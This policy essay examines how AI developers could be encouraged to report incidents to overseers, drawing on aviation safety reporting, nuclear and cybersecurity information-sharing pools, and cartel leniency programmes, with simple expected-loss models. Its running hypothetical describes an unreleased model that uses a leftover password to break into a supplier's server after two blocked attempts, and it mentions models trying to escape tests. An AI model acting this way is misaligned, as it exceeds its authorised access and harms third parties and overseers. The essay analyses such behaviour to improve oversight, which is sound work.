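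The Schiphol case is more relevant to fear of punishment than to onward sharing, because a jet aborting its takeoff at a major airport would have come to light without any report. The Dutch response is relevant to sharing, though, because an investigating judge, advised by an industry panel, now decides whether a prosecutor may proceed with such a case. This adds a check before prosecution without promising anyone immunity.

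### Programs inside American airlines

Unlike NASA's system, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) includes the regulator. An airline, its employees' union and the FAA each appoint a member to a committee that reads employees' reports and decides together what to do about them. If the committee accepts a report and it is the only evidence of a violation, the FAA takes no action against the employee. If there is other evidence, the FAA normally does no more than warn or counsel the employee.

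A joint committee makes sense because both the airline and the FAA can discipline a pilot. The GAIN Working Group E guide describes how Alaska Airlines set up its own no-blame reporting system but left out staff with FAA licenses. The airline could promise not to discipline them itself, but it couldn't make that promise for the FAA. ASAP solves this by getting the airline and the FAA to agree in advance, much as overseers A and B would have to.

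In the late 2000s that agreement broke down at several airlines. Pilots' ASAP programs lapsed, including the one at American Airlines in 2008, when unions and managers could not agree on when a company could discipline someone who had reported. The programs later returned. The lapses make a poor natural experiment, because an airline without ASAP receives no ASAP reports whatever its pilots think, and those pilots could still report to NASA. They do show that leniency from the regulator was not enough, since the unions were willing to give up the whole program over what the company, which also read the reports, might do.

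The number of reports in a working program is also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in the foundation's program for charter operators, fewer than the year before. The foundation sees the decline as an encouraging sign that operators are fixing problems, but plans to check whether people are just tired of reporting.

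### Compulsory and protected in the EU

Europe followed the Danish approach. A 2003 directive called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting in member states. In November 2015, Regulation 376/2014 replaced it with rules that bind every state directly. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed types of events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. They can report anything else voluntarily.

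In return, employers may not punish staff for what they report, and states may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover willful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk, and national criminal law still applies. States must also keep people's names out of their national databases.

The words "only because" leave the same gap as "solely" in CIRCIA. Similar wording is older than the regulation. Britain's aviation regulator had long promised not to prosecute inadvertent violations that it learned of only through its compulsory reporting scheme. New Zealand's regulator used its own discretion to try something similar, setting the threshold for punishment at recklessness rather than carelessness. According to GAIN Working Group E, the regulator did not believe its promise could fully convince the industry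 while the law still made carelessness an offense.

Regulation 376/2014 shows that a government can require reports and also protect the people who make them. American state laws on AI require a few reports but offer very little protection, which states could add while keeping the requirement.

### Why a few AI developers are easy to recognize

Aviation reporting systems mostly protect individuals. NASA says its reports come from individuals, not businesses, even when an airline forwards them. Once the name is removed, a great many people could have written a given report. A pilot who writes in is one of many thousands, flying a common type of aircraft on a route that dozens of others flew that week. Even in Denmark, a small country, more than 6,000 people held aviation licenses when the law took effect.

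An AI incident report would usually come from one of a handful of companies, so the details in a published account could reveal which one. Suppose a neutral body published this account of the supplier break-in: "During a programming test, an unreleased model found an old password and used it to enter a parts supplier's server." Perhaps six companies could have written it. Adding that the model could work for 20 hours on its own might narrow the list to three. If the account also says which tools the model had, anyone who follows the industry may be able to name the company. The supplier can identify the company from its own logs.

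A report on an AI agent's security failure needs detail to be useful. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper by 23 experts, says such a report might have to include the agent's memory and who changed it, its level of autonomy, the tools it used, the systems it connected to, and logs of what it did at each step. An editor could make all these details vague to hide the developer's identity, but readers might then learn only that an agent did something it shouldn't have.

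A variation on the two-overseer model shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose the overseers do not share their own findings, so a silent developer expects to lose 7, as before. A neutral body offers a receipt that halves both overseers' penalties. If nobody recognizes the developer in the published report, its expected loss falls to 3.5. If both overseers recognize it, they impose half of their combined penalty of 50, which is 25. With a probability *q* of recognition, the expected loss from reporting is

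25*q* + 3.5(1 − *q*).

This equals 7 when *q* is about 0.16, so a one-in-six chance of recognition cancels out the benefit of the receipt. An overseer guessing at random among six companies would be right that often, but would need more than a guess to impose a penalty.

If the overseers may not use the report or anything derived from it, the developer loses 3.5 whether or not the overseers recognize it. Pilots have both anonymity and a limit on use, so they would still be protected if they lost one. An AI developer would have to rely mostly on the limit on use.

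Reports from pilots and AI developers also differ in what needs fixing. An airport can repaint a confusing taxiway without knowing which pilot reported it, but when a developer reports that its model keeps trying to escape from tests, the developer's own model needs fixing. An overseer cannot verify that fix without knowing whose model it is, and a neutral body that has destroyed the developer's name cannot provide it.

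### What a neutral body for AI could look like

Several proposals borrow from aviation. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes that AI incidents be reported to an independent outside organization, such as a government agency or a professional association. Some reports would be mandatory, companies and individuals could submit others voluntarily, and members of the public could send in their own. A separate agency would investigate the most serious incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Wei and Heim suggest that governments keep learning and punishment in separate systems, in which case the one for learning could be voluntary and modeled on the FAA's programs.

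The two-agency arrangement fits the invented case fairly well. Under rules like NASA's, the neutral body would keep the reports of the two attempts that the firewall blocked, because they caused no harm. The break-in might count as an accident or even a crime, and then the neutral body would pass the report to the authorities with the company's name attached. This disclosure may not matter much, since the supplier has its own evidence of the break-in.

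Dixon and Frase also want standardized data, which could make a developer easier to identify. This problem has several possible solutions, each with a tradeoff.

The neutral body could draw reports from a larger group. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different kinds of aviation workers. An AI body could similarly take reports from cloud providers, security firms and the thousands of businesses that run AI agents. It would then be hard to tell who had reported a misbehaving agent. A developer reporting on its own unreleased model would still be identifiable, because nobody else has that model.

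The body could also wait and publish patterns instead of single cases. If three developers report that their models have searched old files for passwords, the body can warn everyone about that behavior without describing any one incident. But if such reports arrive every two months, the warning would come four months after the first report. The body could shorten the delay by sending an early private alert to companies that might have the same problem, but those companies are also the most likely to recognize which competitor filed the report.

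The body could instead accept that some readers will work out who the developer is, and focus on limiting what they may do with that knowledge. Penalties for officials who leak, as in Denmark, would help, as would a limit on the use of reports that also covers evidence derived from them. A law could also require an independent judge to approve any prosecution that follows a report, as in the Netherlands. These protections need legislation that binds both state and federal authorities.

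*Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, guidance from Europe's air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, recommends separating whoever collects reports from whoever can punish staff. It notes that staff may find a regulator easier to talk to than their employer, but that the regulator can take away their licenses. For AI developers in the United States, NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA because it does not fine anyone, but before hosting confidential reports it would have to separate them from those that go to the NSA and CISA.

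Any such body would also have to protect its files from theft. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns about leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself, and detailed accounts of how AI agents break into systems would be an attractive target. NASA reduces this risk by destroying the original reports. An AI body could do the same, but it might destroy logs that analysts would understand only after a similar failure happened elsewhere.

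## Shared databases and joint forums

In a shared database or joint forum, the organizations that read the reports are also supposed to write them, whereas a pilot can read NASA's safety alerts without ever having filed a report. A company in such a pool has to worry about every other member, rather than the single agency with a known purpose that it would face in a referral. It may also wonder why it should contribute when it can read what the others send in.

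### The free-rider problem

Suppose six developers agree to tell each other about their incidents. Each report takes 3 points from its writer, counting the engineers' time and the risk of embarrassment, and gives 1 point to each of the other five. If everyone writes one report, each developer gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that reads the others' reports and writes none keeps the full 5. All six can see this, so nobody writes a report.

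Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied it to computer security in 2003 and concluded that companies would share too little unless they had some other reason to share more.

The usual remedy is to give access only to developers that contribute. A developer then nets 2 if it writes its report and 0 if it writes nothing, so it writes the report. But if the burden of writing a vague report that helps nobody is 0.5, the developer nets 4.5 by sending that instead. Somebody has to judge the reports, and competitors are poorly placed to judge each other, so many pools have a trusted host that is independent of the members. The host can also remove names before passing a report on.

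Many pools also have tiers of access, so that only a few members see the most sensitive reports. This matters because each additional reader could leak a report. In the example with two overseers, when they shared nothing, the developer's loss was 4 if it reported to A and 7 if it stayed silent. Suppose A now puts the report in a database with five readers, each with a 2 percent chance of leaking it to B. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6 percent, and a leak raises the developer's loss from 4 to 40. The expected loss from disclosure is then 4 + 0.096 × 36, or about 7.5, so the developer stays silent. With three readers, the expected loss would be about 6.1, and the developer would still report.

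### The airlines' data pool

The FAA and the airlines started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program, or ASIAS, in 2007. It combines employees' safety reports with data from the airlines' flight recorders. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, hosts it. An airline that supplies data can compare itself with the whole industry, for example on how often its planes come in to land too fast, but it can't look up a particular competitor. The FAA has agreed not to use the flight data to punish anyone, except for crimes and deliberate violations.

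The airlines that have joined the pool operate nearly all US commercial flights. The pool is so large partly because flight recorders supply much of the data automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to report a bad landing. Airlines also have little to gain from a competitor's crash, which can scare passengers away from flying. Employees' reports are still voluntary, and the size of the pool doesn't show what share of events they cover.

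The protections have had a drawback for the regulator. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors had only limited access to the pool. Having the data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Better disclosure would not have prevented the crash, because the information was already available. The National Transportation Safety Board found that existing data showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there.

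An AI developer could copy the automatic part of ASIAS by sending a host every alarm from its test environments. The two attempts the firewall blocked would then enter the pool without anyone having to admit to them, but the developer would still choose which alarms to install.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. Members also report equipment failures and other events to INPO, which shares the lessons with all members.

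A company would find it hard to free ride. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership, and INPO's ratings affect a company's premiums. A visiting team may also find what a plant left out of its reports. The companies have an unusually strong interest in each other's safety because a bad accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry. For this reason, the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*.

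The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also put pressure on companies. Many contributed little to the industry's voluntary database of equipment failures, and the NRC considered making participation compulsory. INPO took over the database in the early 1980s and promised to improve it. The NRC held off, but warned in 1983 that it might still write a rule if the database did not work well enough, so companies were contributing voluntarily to avoid being forced to.

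INPO shares its analyses of events with the NRC, which has agreed to keep them confidential. This arrangement later led to a lawsuit over public access. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluation of a plant, but they leave the details out of their public reports. Companies must still report serious events directly to the NRC, so the confidential channel is most useful for lesser problems and for frank opinions about how well a plant's staff do their jobs.

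Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the decades after INPO was founded, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, and we can't infer from the fall in shutdowns what share of their problems the companies reported.

AI developers are less dependent on each other than nuclear companies are. A disaster caused by one developer's model could bring strict rules for all of them, but an embarrassing break-in at one developer may just send that developer's customers to a competitor.

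### Cybersecurity sharing centers

Banks, power companies and other industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centers after a presidential directive in 1998. Members tell each other about attacks, usually through the center's staff. They label what they send by who may see it, from red (only the people in that exchange) to clear (anyone). Some centers also let members submit reports anonymously.

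Some of the clearest evidence of free riding comes from the US government's automated exchange, whose membership later fell by more than half. In June 2018, the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 companies and other organizations outside the federal government had signed up to receive its information, but only six were sending any in. Some participants were themselves sharing centers, so more than six organizations may have supplied the information. Fear of lawsuits doesn't easily explain the gap, because the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law already protected companies that contributed. Companies could get free access without contributing, and contributing took technical work.

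The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people, had a similar experience. It collected web addresses that criminals were using during the pandemic. Bouwman and colleagues found in 2022 that its blocklist mostly repackaged information from existing industry sources. The small amount of original information was the most useful part. Only about a quarter of the listed addresses that actually concerned COVID-19 were already known to other detection systems.

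These centers mostly exchange facts about attackers, such as an address to block. A bank loses little by reporting that someone tried to break in, but an AI developer would be reporting what its own model did. Cybersecurity figures may therefore well overstate how much developers would contribute.

### Forums of regulators

When the members of a forum are regulators, they exchange information about companies rather than about themselves. The regulators benefit, but the company that supplied the information bears most of the risk.

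The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition, privacy, communications and financial services. In April 2024 it began a one-year pilot of an AI and Digital Hub. A company with a new product could ask a question that concerned at least two of the regulators and get a single informal answer for free. The forum then published anonymized case studies so that other companies could use the advice.

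The Hub pilot showed that some companies will talk to several regulators at once, but those companies were asking about plans, and none had to disclose an incident such as a model breaking into someone's server. Surveying the Hub's users can show whether they liked getting one answer instead of two, but it can't measure a chilling effect, because a company that didn't want the privacy regulator to hear its question would not have applied. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to survey eligible companies that did not apply.

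Banking has an older arrangement, the *supervisory college*, which brings together the authorities that oversee a large international bank in different countries. The supervisor from the bank's home country runs it. Many colleges are also tiered, with a core group for the countries where the bank matters most and a wider group that gets less detail.

Bank supervisors in different countries share information most openly when a bank is healthy and there is little to report. In a 2011 World Bank paper, Katia D'Hulster explained why their incentives diverge as a bank weakens. If the home supervisor warns the others, they may stop the bank from moving money out of their countries to protect local depositors, which could cause the bank to fail. An AI overseer could be similarly tempted to withhold bad news about a developer if its government wanted that developer to succeed.

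We can't learn much about voluntary disclosure from colleges of bank supervisors, because their members can demand the records they want. Few AI overseers have comparable access, so they can't rely as heavily on each other to fill in what a developer leaves out.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum is the main information-sharing arrangement that AI developers have built for themselves. The Forum hosts it and has set up legal and technical systems meant to let members speak candidly while protecting their intellectual property. The agreement's scope is deliberately narrow, so that information goes to the teams already working on a particular risk.

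The agreement lists permitted uses, such as improving threat detection and safety tests, which in effect limits how competitors can use what they learn about each other. That limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who reads that a rival's model can hack for 20 hours without help can't forget it when planning the next training run.

The supplier break-in would probably qualify for sharing as a capability of concern, since the Forum's examples include offensive hacking and model autonomy. But none of the agreement's three categories clearly covers mistakes like the engineers leaving an old password in a file or the staff taking a week to read the logs. A developer could therefore share the technically interesting part of the incident without disclosing these embarrassing mistakes.

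In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better than formal incident reporting for near misses and other early warnings. It worries that a broad legal duty to report would discourage companies from sharing them and overwhelm officials with reports. The argument is reasonable, but relying on voluntary channels at present could mean that five competitors hear about the two blocked attempts while no government does.

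In its brief, the Forum calls the first year's results promising and says that shared information led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. The brief doesn't give the number of reports or say how many of the six companies contributed, so this claim could be true even if one company did all the sharing and the other five only read the reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reviewed each company in late 2025 and said the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not among the six, systematically shared incident data with other companies. Outsiders like xAI may still benefit, because the Forum plans to distribute safety tools across the industry. That would be good for safety but would give companies less reason to join and contribute.

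In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their tools from hacking systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The reported terms don't include exchanging incident reports, so the accord doesn't appear to have created another pool of them.

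### Antitrust limits on sharing with competitors

Competitors who meet to discuss safety could use the meeting to fix prices or agree on launch dates, which antitrust law forbids. A description of how a model escaped from a test carries little of this risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an exemption for it. But an AI incident report might also reveal what an unreleased model can do and when the company plans to sell it, information that competitors could use to coordinate.

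The public debate in 2026 has mostly been about a much bigger request, an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate a deliberate slowdown of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both the slowdown and the exemption in September. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for new regulations, which he thought would keep new competitors out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the wider administration takes a similar view.

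Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion, and his remarks were not about incident reports. Reading them as a warning against the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would be a mistake, though a cautious company lawyer might still do so.

The FTC is also an awkward place to ask for reassurance. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company asked the FTC to approve a sharing plan, it would be describing its incidents to an agency already investigating it. The company could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department issued one in 2014 for a platform on which companies would exchange information about cyberattacks.

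Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance or quick answers to requests for such letters. One conceded that the lack of an exemption might discourage useful cooperation. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. They were asked about coordinating the release of new capabilities, so they would presumably be less worried about sharing incident reports.

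In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's members share information under current law, so antitrust is not a complete barrier. Nobody has measured how much they leave out because of antitrust law.

A host could reduce the risk by removing launch dates, prices and customer names from reports before competitors see them. Other developers would learn just as much from the supplier break-in without those details.

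### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database and similar public collections avoid the free-rider problem because they draw mainly on press reports and don't depend on developers to contribute. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs one called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news stories from around the world.

These collections are useful for studying what the public already knows. They would list the supplier break-in if a newspaper wrote about it, but would almost certainly never list the blocked attempts. They also depend indirectly on developers' candor. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of the hacking incidents of 2026 came to light only because the companies reported them.

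In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. If overseers adopted it, they could match their confidential reports against the public record and see how often developers disclose incidents that never reach the press. That would measure developers' candor better than either the confidential reports or the public record alone.

The databases themselves may discourage disclosure, since an entry is easy to find and stays there for years. There doesn't seem to be any study of whether developers take this into account.

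### Sharing between governments

Government testing institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with members including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have mostly compared methods, for instance by running the same tests on the same models and working out why their results differed. This doesn't require developers to admit to any problems, so it provides little evidence about incident reporting.

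A more relevant case is the American and British AI safety institutes' joint testing of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Each developer gave both governments early access, which suggests that a second overseer does not necessarily deter a company from sharing. But the developers knew exactly who would see the results, and neither institute could fine them.

The newest channel is between the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used the term "AI-related incidents". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China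 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, with the two presidents about to meet again in November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

The usual model for such a channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that governments know what their own missiles are doing, but private companies hold the most advanced AI, so a government can warn the other side only about what its companies have disclosed. She thinks the channel would be pointless unless governments also regulated those companies.

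The American and Chinese governments have their own free-rider problem. Each would like early word of the other's incidents, but every alert it sends reveals something about what its country's models can do. An American developer that reports a model's escape to the US government also can't yet know whether the report will be passed on to China, where some of its competitors are, and that uncertainty alone could keep it from reporting.

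Developers also have a good reason to report. If an American model breaks into a Chinese power grid, China may discover the intrusion and take it for an attack, and officials in Washington can't explain what happened unless the developer has told them. To explain it, they would need to tell Beijing which systems were affected and how to stop the model, but probably not how the model was built or what else it can do. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with limited technical exchanges of roughly this kind. If a published rule set these limits on what officials share, developers would know in advance what Beijing would learn from their reports.

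## Leniency programs with more than one authority

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. Cartels take care to leave little evidence, so competition authorities rely heavily on members that confess. They encourage this with *leniency programs*, which spare or reduce punishment for wrongdoers that confess and cooperate. Many cartels operate in several countries, so the authorities have also had to decide whether to tell each other about the confessions they receive.

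### The race to confess

Suppose two glassmakers have been fixing prices and an authority opens an investigation. It has a 30 percent chance of proving its case, and the fine is $20 million for each company. If both stay silent, each expects to pay $6 million. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays the full $20 million. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and avoiding the fine, so each expects to pay $10 million. Each company therefore does better by confessing, whatever the other does, even though both would expect to pay less if they both stayed silent.

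This pressure comes from reserving immunity for the first to confess. If the authority forgave everyone who came forward, a glassmaker could safely wait to see whether the investigation got anywhere. Later applicants can still get reduced fines, though. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1* (2019), known as the ECN+ Directive, defines leniency as both immunity from fines and reductions in them. The European Commission cuts the second company's fine by up to half if it adds useful evidence.

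A company that finds a cartel in one of its divisions rarely has all the evidence at once. Many programs therefore offer a *marker*, which holds the company's place in the queue. The company's lawyer calls the authority, names the product and says roughly what happened, and the authority gives the company a few weeks to investigate. If the company returns with the evidence it promised, it keeps its place, even if another cartel member confessed fully the day after the call. It then has to hand over documents, make its staff available and keep cooperating until the case ends. Under the directive's chapter *Leniency Programmes for Secret Cartels*, it must not have destroyed evidence or told anyone except other competition authorities that it was thinking of applying.

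The United States started the first such program in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993, according to White & Case (2026). Under the early version, prosecutors could decide against granting immunity, and a company could not get it once an investigation had begun. The revision made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation, and possible after one had begun. The Justice Department says that applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. The department is describing its own program, but the size of the increase suggests that companies care a great deal about knowing in advance what they will get.

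### Confessing in one country

Immunity granted by one authority does not bind another. The European Competition Network's *ECN Model Leniency Programme* (2012) warns that an application to one authority does not count as an application to any other, and advises companies to apply to every authority that might take the case.

In June 2007 the shipping company DHL told the European Commission about a cartel in freight forwarding, and the next month it filed a short leniency application in Italy. The Italian authority read that application as covering sea and air freight but not road freight. Another cartel member, Schenker, applied in Italy for road freight that December and received immunity, while DHL was fined. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that the Italian authority did not have to interpret DHL's application in the light of what DHL had told the Commission.

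If the authorities had simply shared everything, DHL's first confession might have protected it in Italy, or it might just have given the Italians the evidence to fine it. Choi and Gerlach (2010), in *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation*, model the second possibility. Two firms run the same cartel in two countries. Each country has an authority that investigates when it gets a lead, and each gives amnesty to the first firm that confesses to it. A confession ends the cartel in that country for the time being. Choi and Gerlach compare three arrangements:

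- The authorities share nothing.
- They share leads and whatever their own investigations turn up, but keep confessions confidential.
- They share confessions too, and a shared confession is enough to convict both firms in the other country.

Each glassmaker earns 5 in each country while the cartel lasts, and the fine is 20 per firm per country. Both authorities have opened investigations, each with a 30 percent chance of succeeding. If the authorities share no information, a firm that stays silent expects to keep 0.7 × 10 = 7 in profits and pay 0.3 × 40 = 12 in fines, so it expects to lose 5.

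If the authorities share their findings, a successful investigation in either country leads to conviction in both. The chance of escaping conviction falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and each firm's expected loss from staying silent rises to 15.5. The firms lose less if both confess to the same authority. Each then expects to pay 10 in that country, because each is equally likely to be first. In the other country, each expects 3.5 in profits and 6 in fines, so its total expected loss is 12.5. But if the authorities also share confessions, both firms pay the full fine in the second country, where neither has applied for leniency, and each firm's expected loss rises to 30.

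The table gives the losses for each arrangement, and for a second case in which each investigation has a 50 percent chance.

| Chance of success | What authorities share | Loss if silent | Loss if firms confess to one | Loss if firms confess to both | Firms confess to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Nothing | 5 | 12.5 | 20 | Neither |
| 30 percent | Leads and findings | 15.5 | 12.5 | 20 | One |
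| 30 percent | Confessions too | 15.5 | 30 | 20 | Neither |
| 50 percent | Nothing | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | Neither |
| 50 percent | Leads and findings | 27.5 | 17.5 | 20 | One |
| 50 percent | Confessions too | 27.5 | 30 | 20 | Both |

The firms together choose the smallest loss. Each could be tempted to confess alone, but that would permanently end the cartel in both countries, and in this example the firms value their future profits enough to resist.

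Sharing findings never reduces confessions in the model, but sharing the confessions themselves can reduce or increase them. With these fines and profits, sharing confessions stops the firms from confessing when each investigation has between about a 24 and a 37 percent chance of success, and makes them confess to both authorities when the chance is between 37 and 60 percent. Outside these ranges, it changes nothing. When fines are higher, sharing confessions can also keep the cartel from forming.

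In the earlier example with two overseers, the developer stayed silent under full sharing because overseer B gave no credit. Here the second authority also offers amnesty, but only to firms that apply to it. Firms can therefore respond to sharing by applying to the second authority too instead of staying silent, and they do so when the investigators are good enough.

Choi and Gerlach conclude that authorities are right to be cautious about sharing confessions. Their result is theoretical and depends on the assumption that a shared confession makes conviction certain, but they give an example of a company that benefited from settling in one country. In 1995 Canada Pipe pleaded guilty in Canada to taking part in an iron pipe cartel and got a reduced fine. American authorities were investigating at the same time but eventually decided they did not have enough evidence to prosecute.

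Linking confessions can backfire in another way. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) shows that when companies fix the prices of several products, tying leniency for one product to leniency for another can reduce detection, because companies may set up "sacrificial" cartels in minor products to protect the valuable ones. An AI developer could similarly report a trivial escape to build up goodwill before anyone finds a serious one.

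### Waivers and summary applications

American practice comes close to Choi and Gerlach's second arrangement. Scott Hammond, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in 2003 that the division does not give foreign authorities what a leniency applicant has told it unless the applicant agrees. He conceded that some people might find this problematic, since it gives a confessed wrongdoer some control over the investigation, but called it "a necessary inducement".

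An applicant agrees to information sharing by signing a *waiver*. A limited waiver may let two authorities discuss only timing, for example so that they can raid the other cartel members on the same morning. A full waiver lets them exchange documents and compare what witnesses have said. Applicants often sign because they have already confessed to both authorities and would rather not explain everything twice. They have little left to hide by then. This is a little different from the British arrangement in which the cyber agency asks a hacked company for its consent, because that company may be hiding the hack from the regulator.

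A waiver does not help a company that cannot apply to every authority in time. The ECN+ Directive tries to solve this problem with *summary applications*. A company that has applied to the Commission about a cartel covering more than three member states can send each national authority a short form that names the participants, products, countries and dates. The national authority records when the form arrived and normally leaves the case alone while the Commission decides whether to take it. If the Commission declines, the company gets time to file a full application, which counts as filed on the day the summary arrived. Member states had until February 2021 to put the directive into national law, according to the European Commission.

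The system still leaves the company with a lot of paperwork. The directive fell short of the one-stop shop companies had asked for, partly because national authorities do not have to accept applications in English (De Brauw, 2019). A company can also still lose its place if its summary leaves out a product, as happened to DHL.

European authorities have also agreed to a broad use limit on each other's leniency cases, even though they all want to prosecute. When one authority tells the network about a case that began with a confession, the others may not start their own investigations on the basis of that notice, though they may act on information from elsewhere. They exchange the applicant's evidence only if the applicant consents, if it has also applied to the receiving authority, or if that authority promises in writing not to use the evidence to punish the applicant.

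### Why applications fell

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They have partly recovered since. Yearly changes in a later OECD review, which leaves out the United States, imply that applications were at about 36 percent of their 2015 level in 2020, 79 percent in 2023 and 63 percent in 2024. OECD (2025) reports 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016.

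The pandemic explains only part of the decline in leniency applications, which were already about a third lower in 2019 than in 2015. In 2020, authorities carried out 64 percent fewer surprise raids on suspected cartels than the year before, and applications fell by 46 percent. The European Commission received three times as many applications in 2022 as in 2020, which Funke, in *The leniency comeback*, attributes to renewed investigations and a credible threat of enforcement. The timing fits that explanation, although companies may also have delayed confessing because their lawyers had to stay at home.

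One explanation for the earlier fall is that programs receive a rush of old cases when they open and fewer afterward. Another is that big fines have deterred companies from forming cartels. Choi and Gerlach cite a 2009 study by Miller that found a similar pattern in the United States, where cartel discoveries rose around the 1993 reform and then dropped sharply. OECD (2022) found that older programs receive more applications than younger ones. That seems to count against the first explanation, but the countries with the oldest programs also tend to have the largest economies, and so more cartels to report.

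Other explanations for the decline in applications concern what happens to a company after it confesses. Customers may claim damages from it whether or not it cooperated, though Competition Policy International (2022) notes that applications also fell in the United States, where such claims are not new. The company also has to deal with more authorities than before. The OECD follows 66 jurisdictions, of which 61 now have a leniency program, and ten of those programs began in the past decade. CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2019) lists the lack of harmonization among programs as one reason for the decline in Europe.

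This last explanation is the most relevant to onward sharing, and there is little evidence for or against it. Testing it would require checking whether confessions fell faster among cartels spread over many countries than among cartels confined to one, and the totals don't separate the two groups. The OECD also lists the possibility that authorities came to rely on confessions and put less effort into finding cartels themselves, which would have made it safer to keep quiet.

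### Tax evaders and the banks

Sharing between tax authorities seems to have had the opposite effect and led people to come forward. Under a standard the OECD published in 2014, a bank works out where each of its customers lives for tax purposes and reports the account to its own government, which sends the information to the customer's home country once a year. The first exchanges took place in 2017. A German with a secret account in Liechtenstein therefore knew roughly when the German tax office would hear about it, and had a few years to confess first.

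Many account holders disclosed voluntarily in the run-up to the exchange. The OECD said in June 2019 that these disclosures had brought governments more than €95 billion in taxes, interest and penalties since 2009. In 2018, governments exchanged information on 47 million accounts holding about €4.9 trillion. The OECD estimated from preliminary data that the exchange had reduced bank deposits in international financial centers by 20 to 25 percent.

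Automatic exchange doesn't account for all of the €95 billion. Over the same years, the United States prosecuted Swiss banks, and Germany bought stolen customer data from former bank employees. In *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, Langenmayr (2015) uses the German purchases, which began in February 2010 and got wide press coverage, as an example of a sudden rise in the chance of getting caught, and estimates that each German disclosure brought in between €38,000 and €51,000 on average. The prosecutions and purchases didn't depend on governments exchanging data, but they also gave evaders sudden reason to think that the tax office would find out.

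The tax case differs from the cartel case because the governments were sharing what banks told them, not what evaders confessed. In terms of the two-overseer model, the exchange raised the expected loss from silence but did not change the loss from disclosure, since the evader usually owed tax to only one country and that country was offering the discount.

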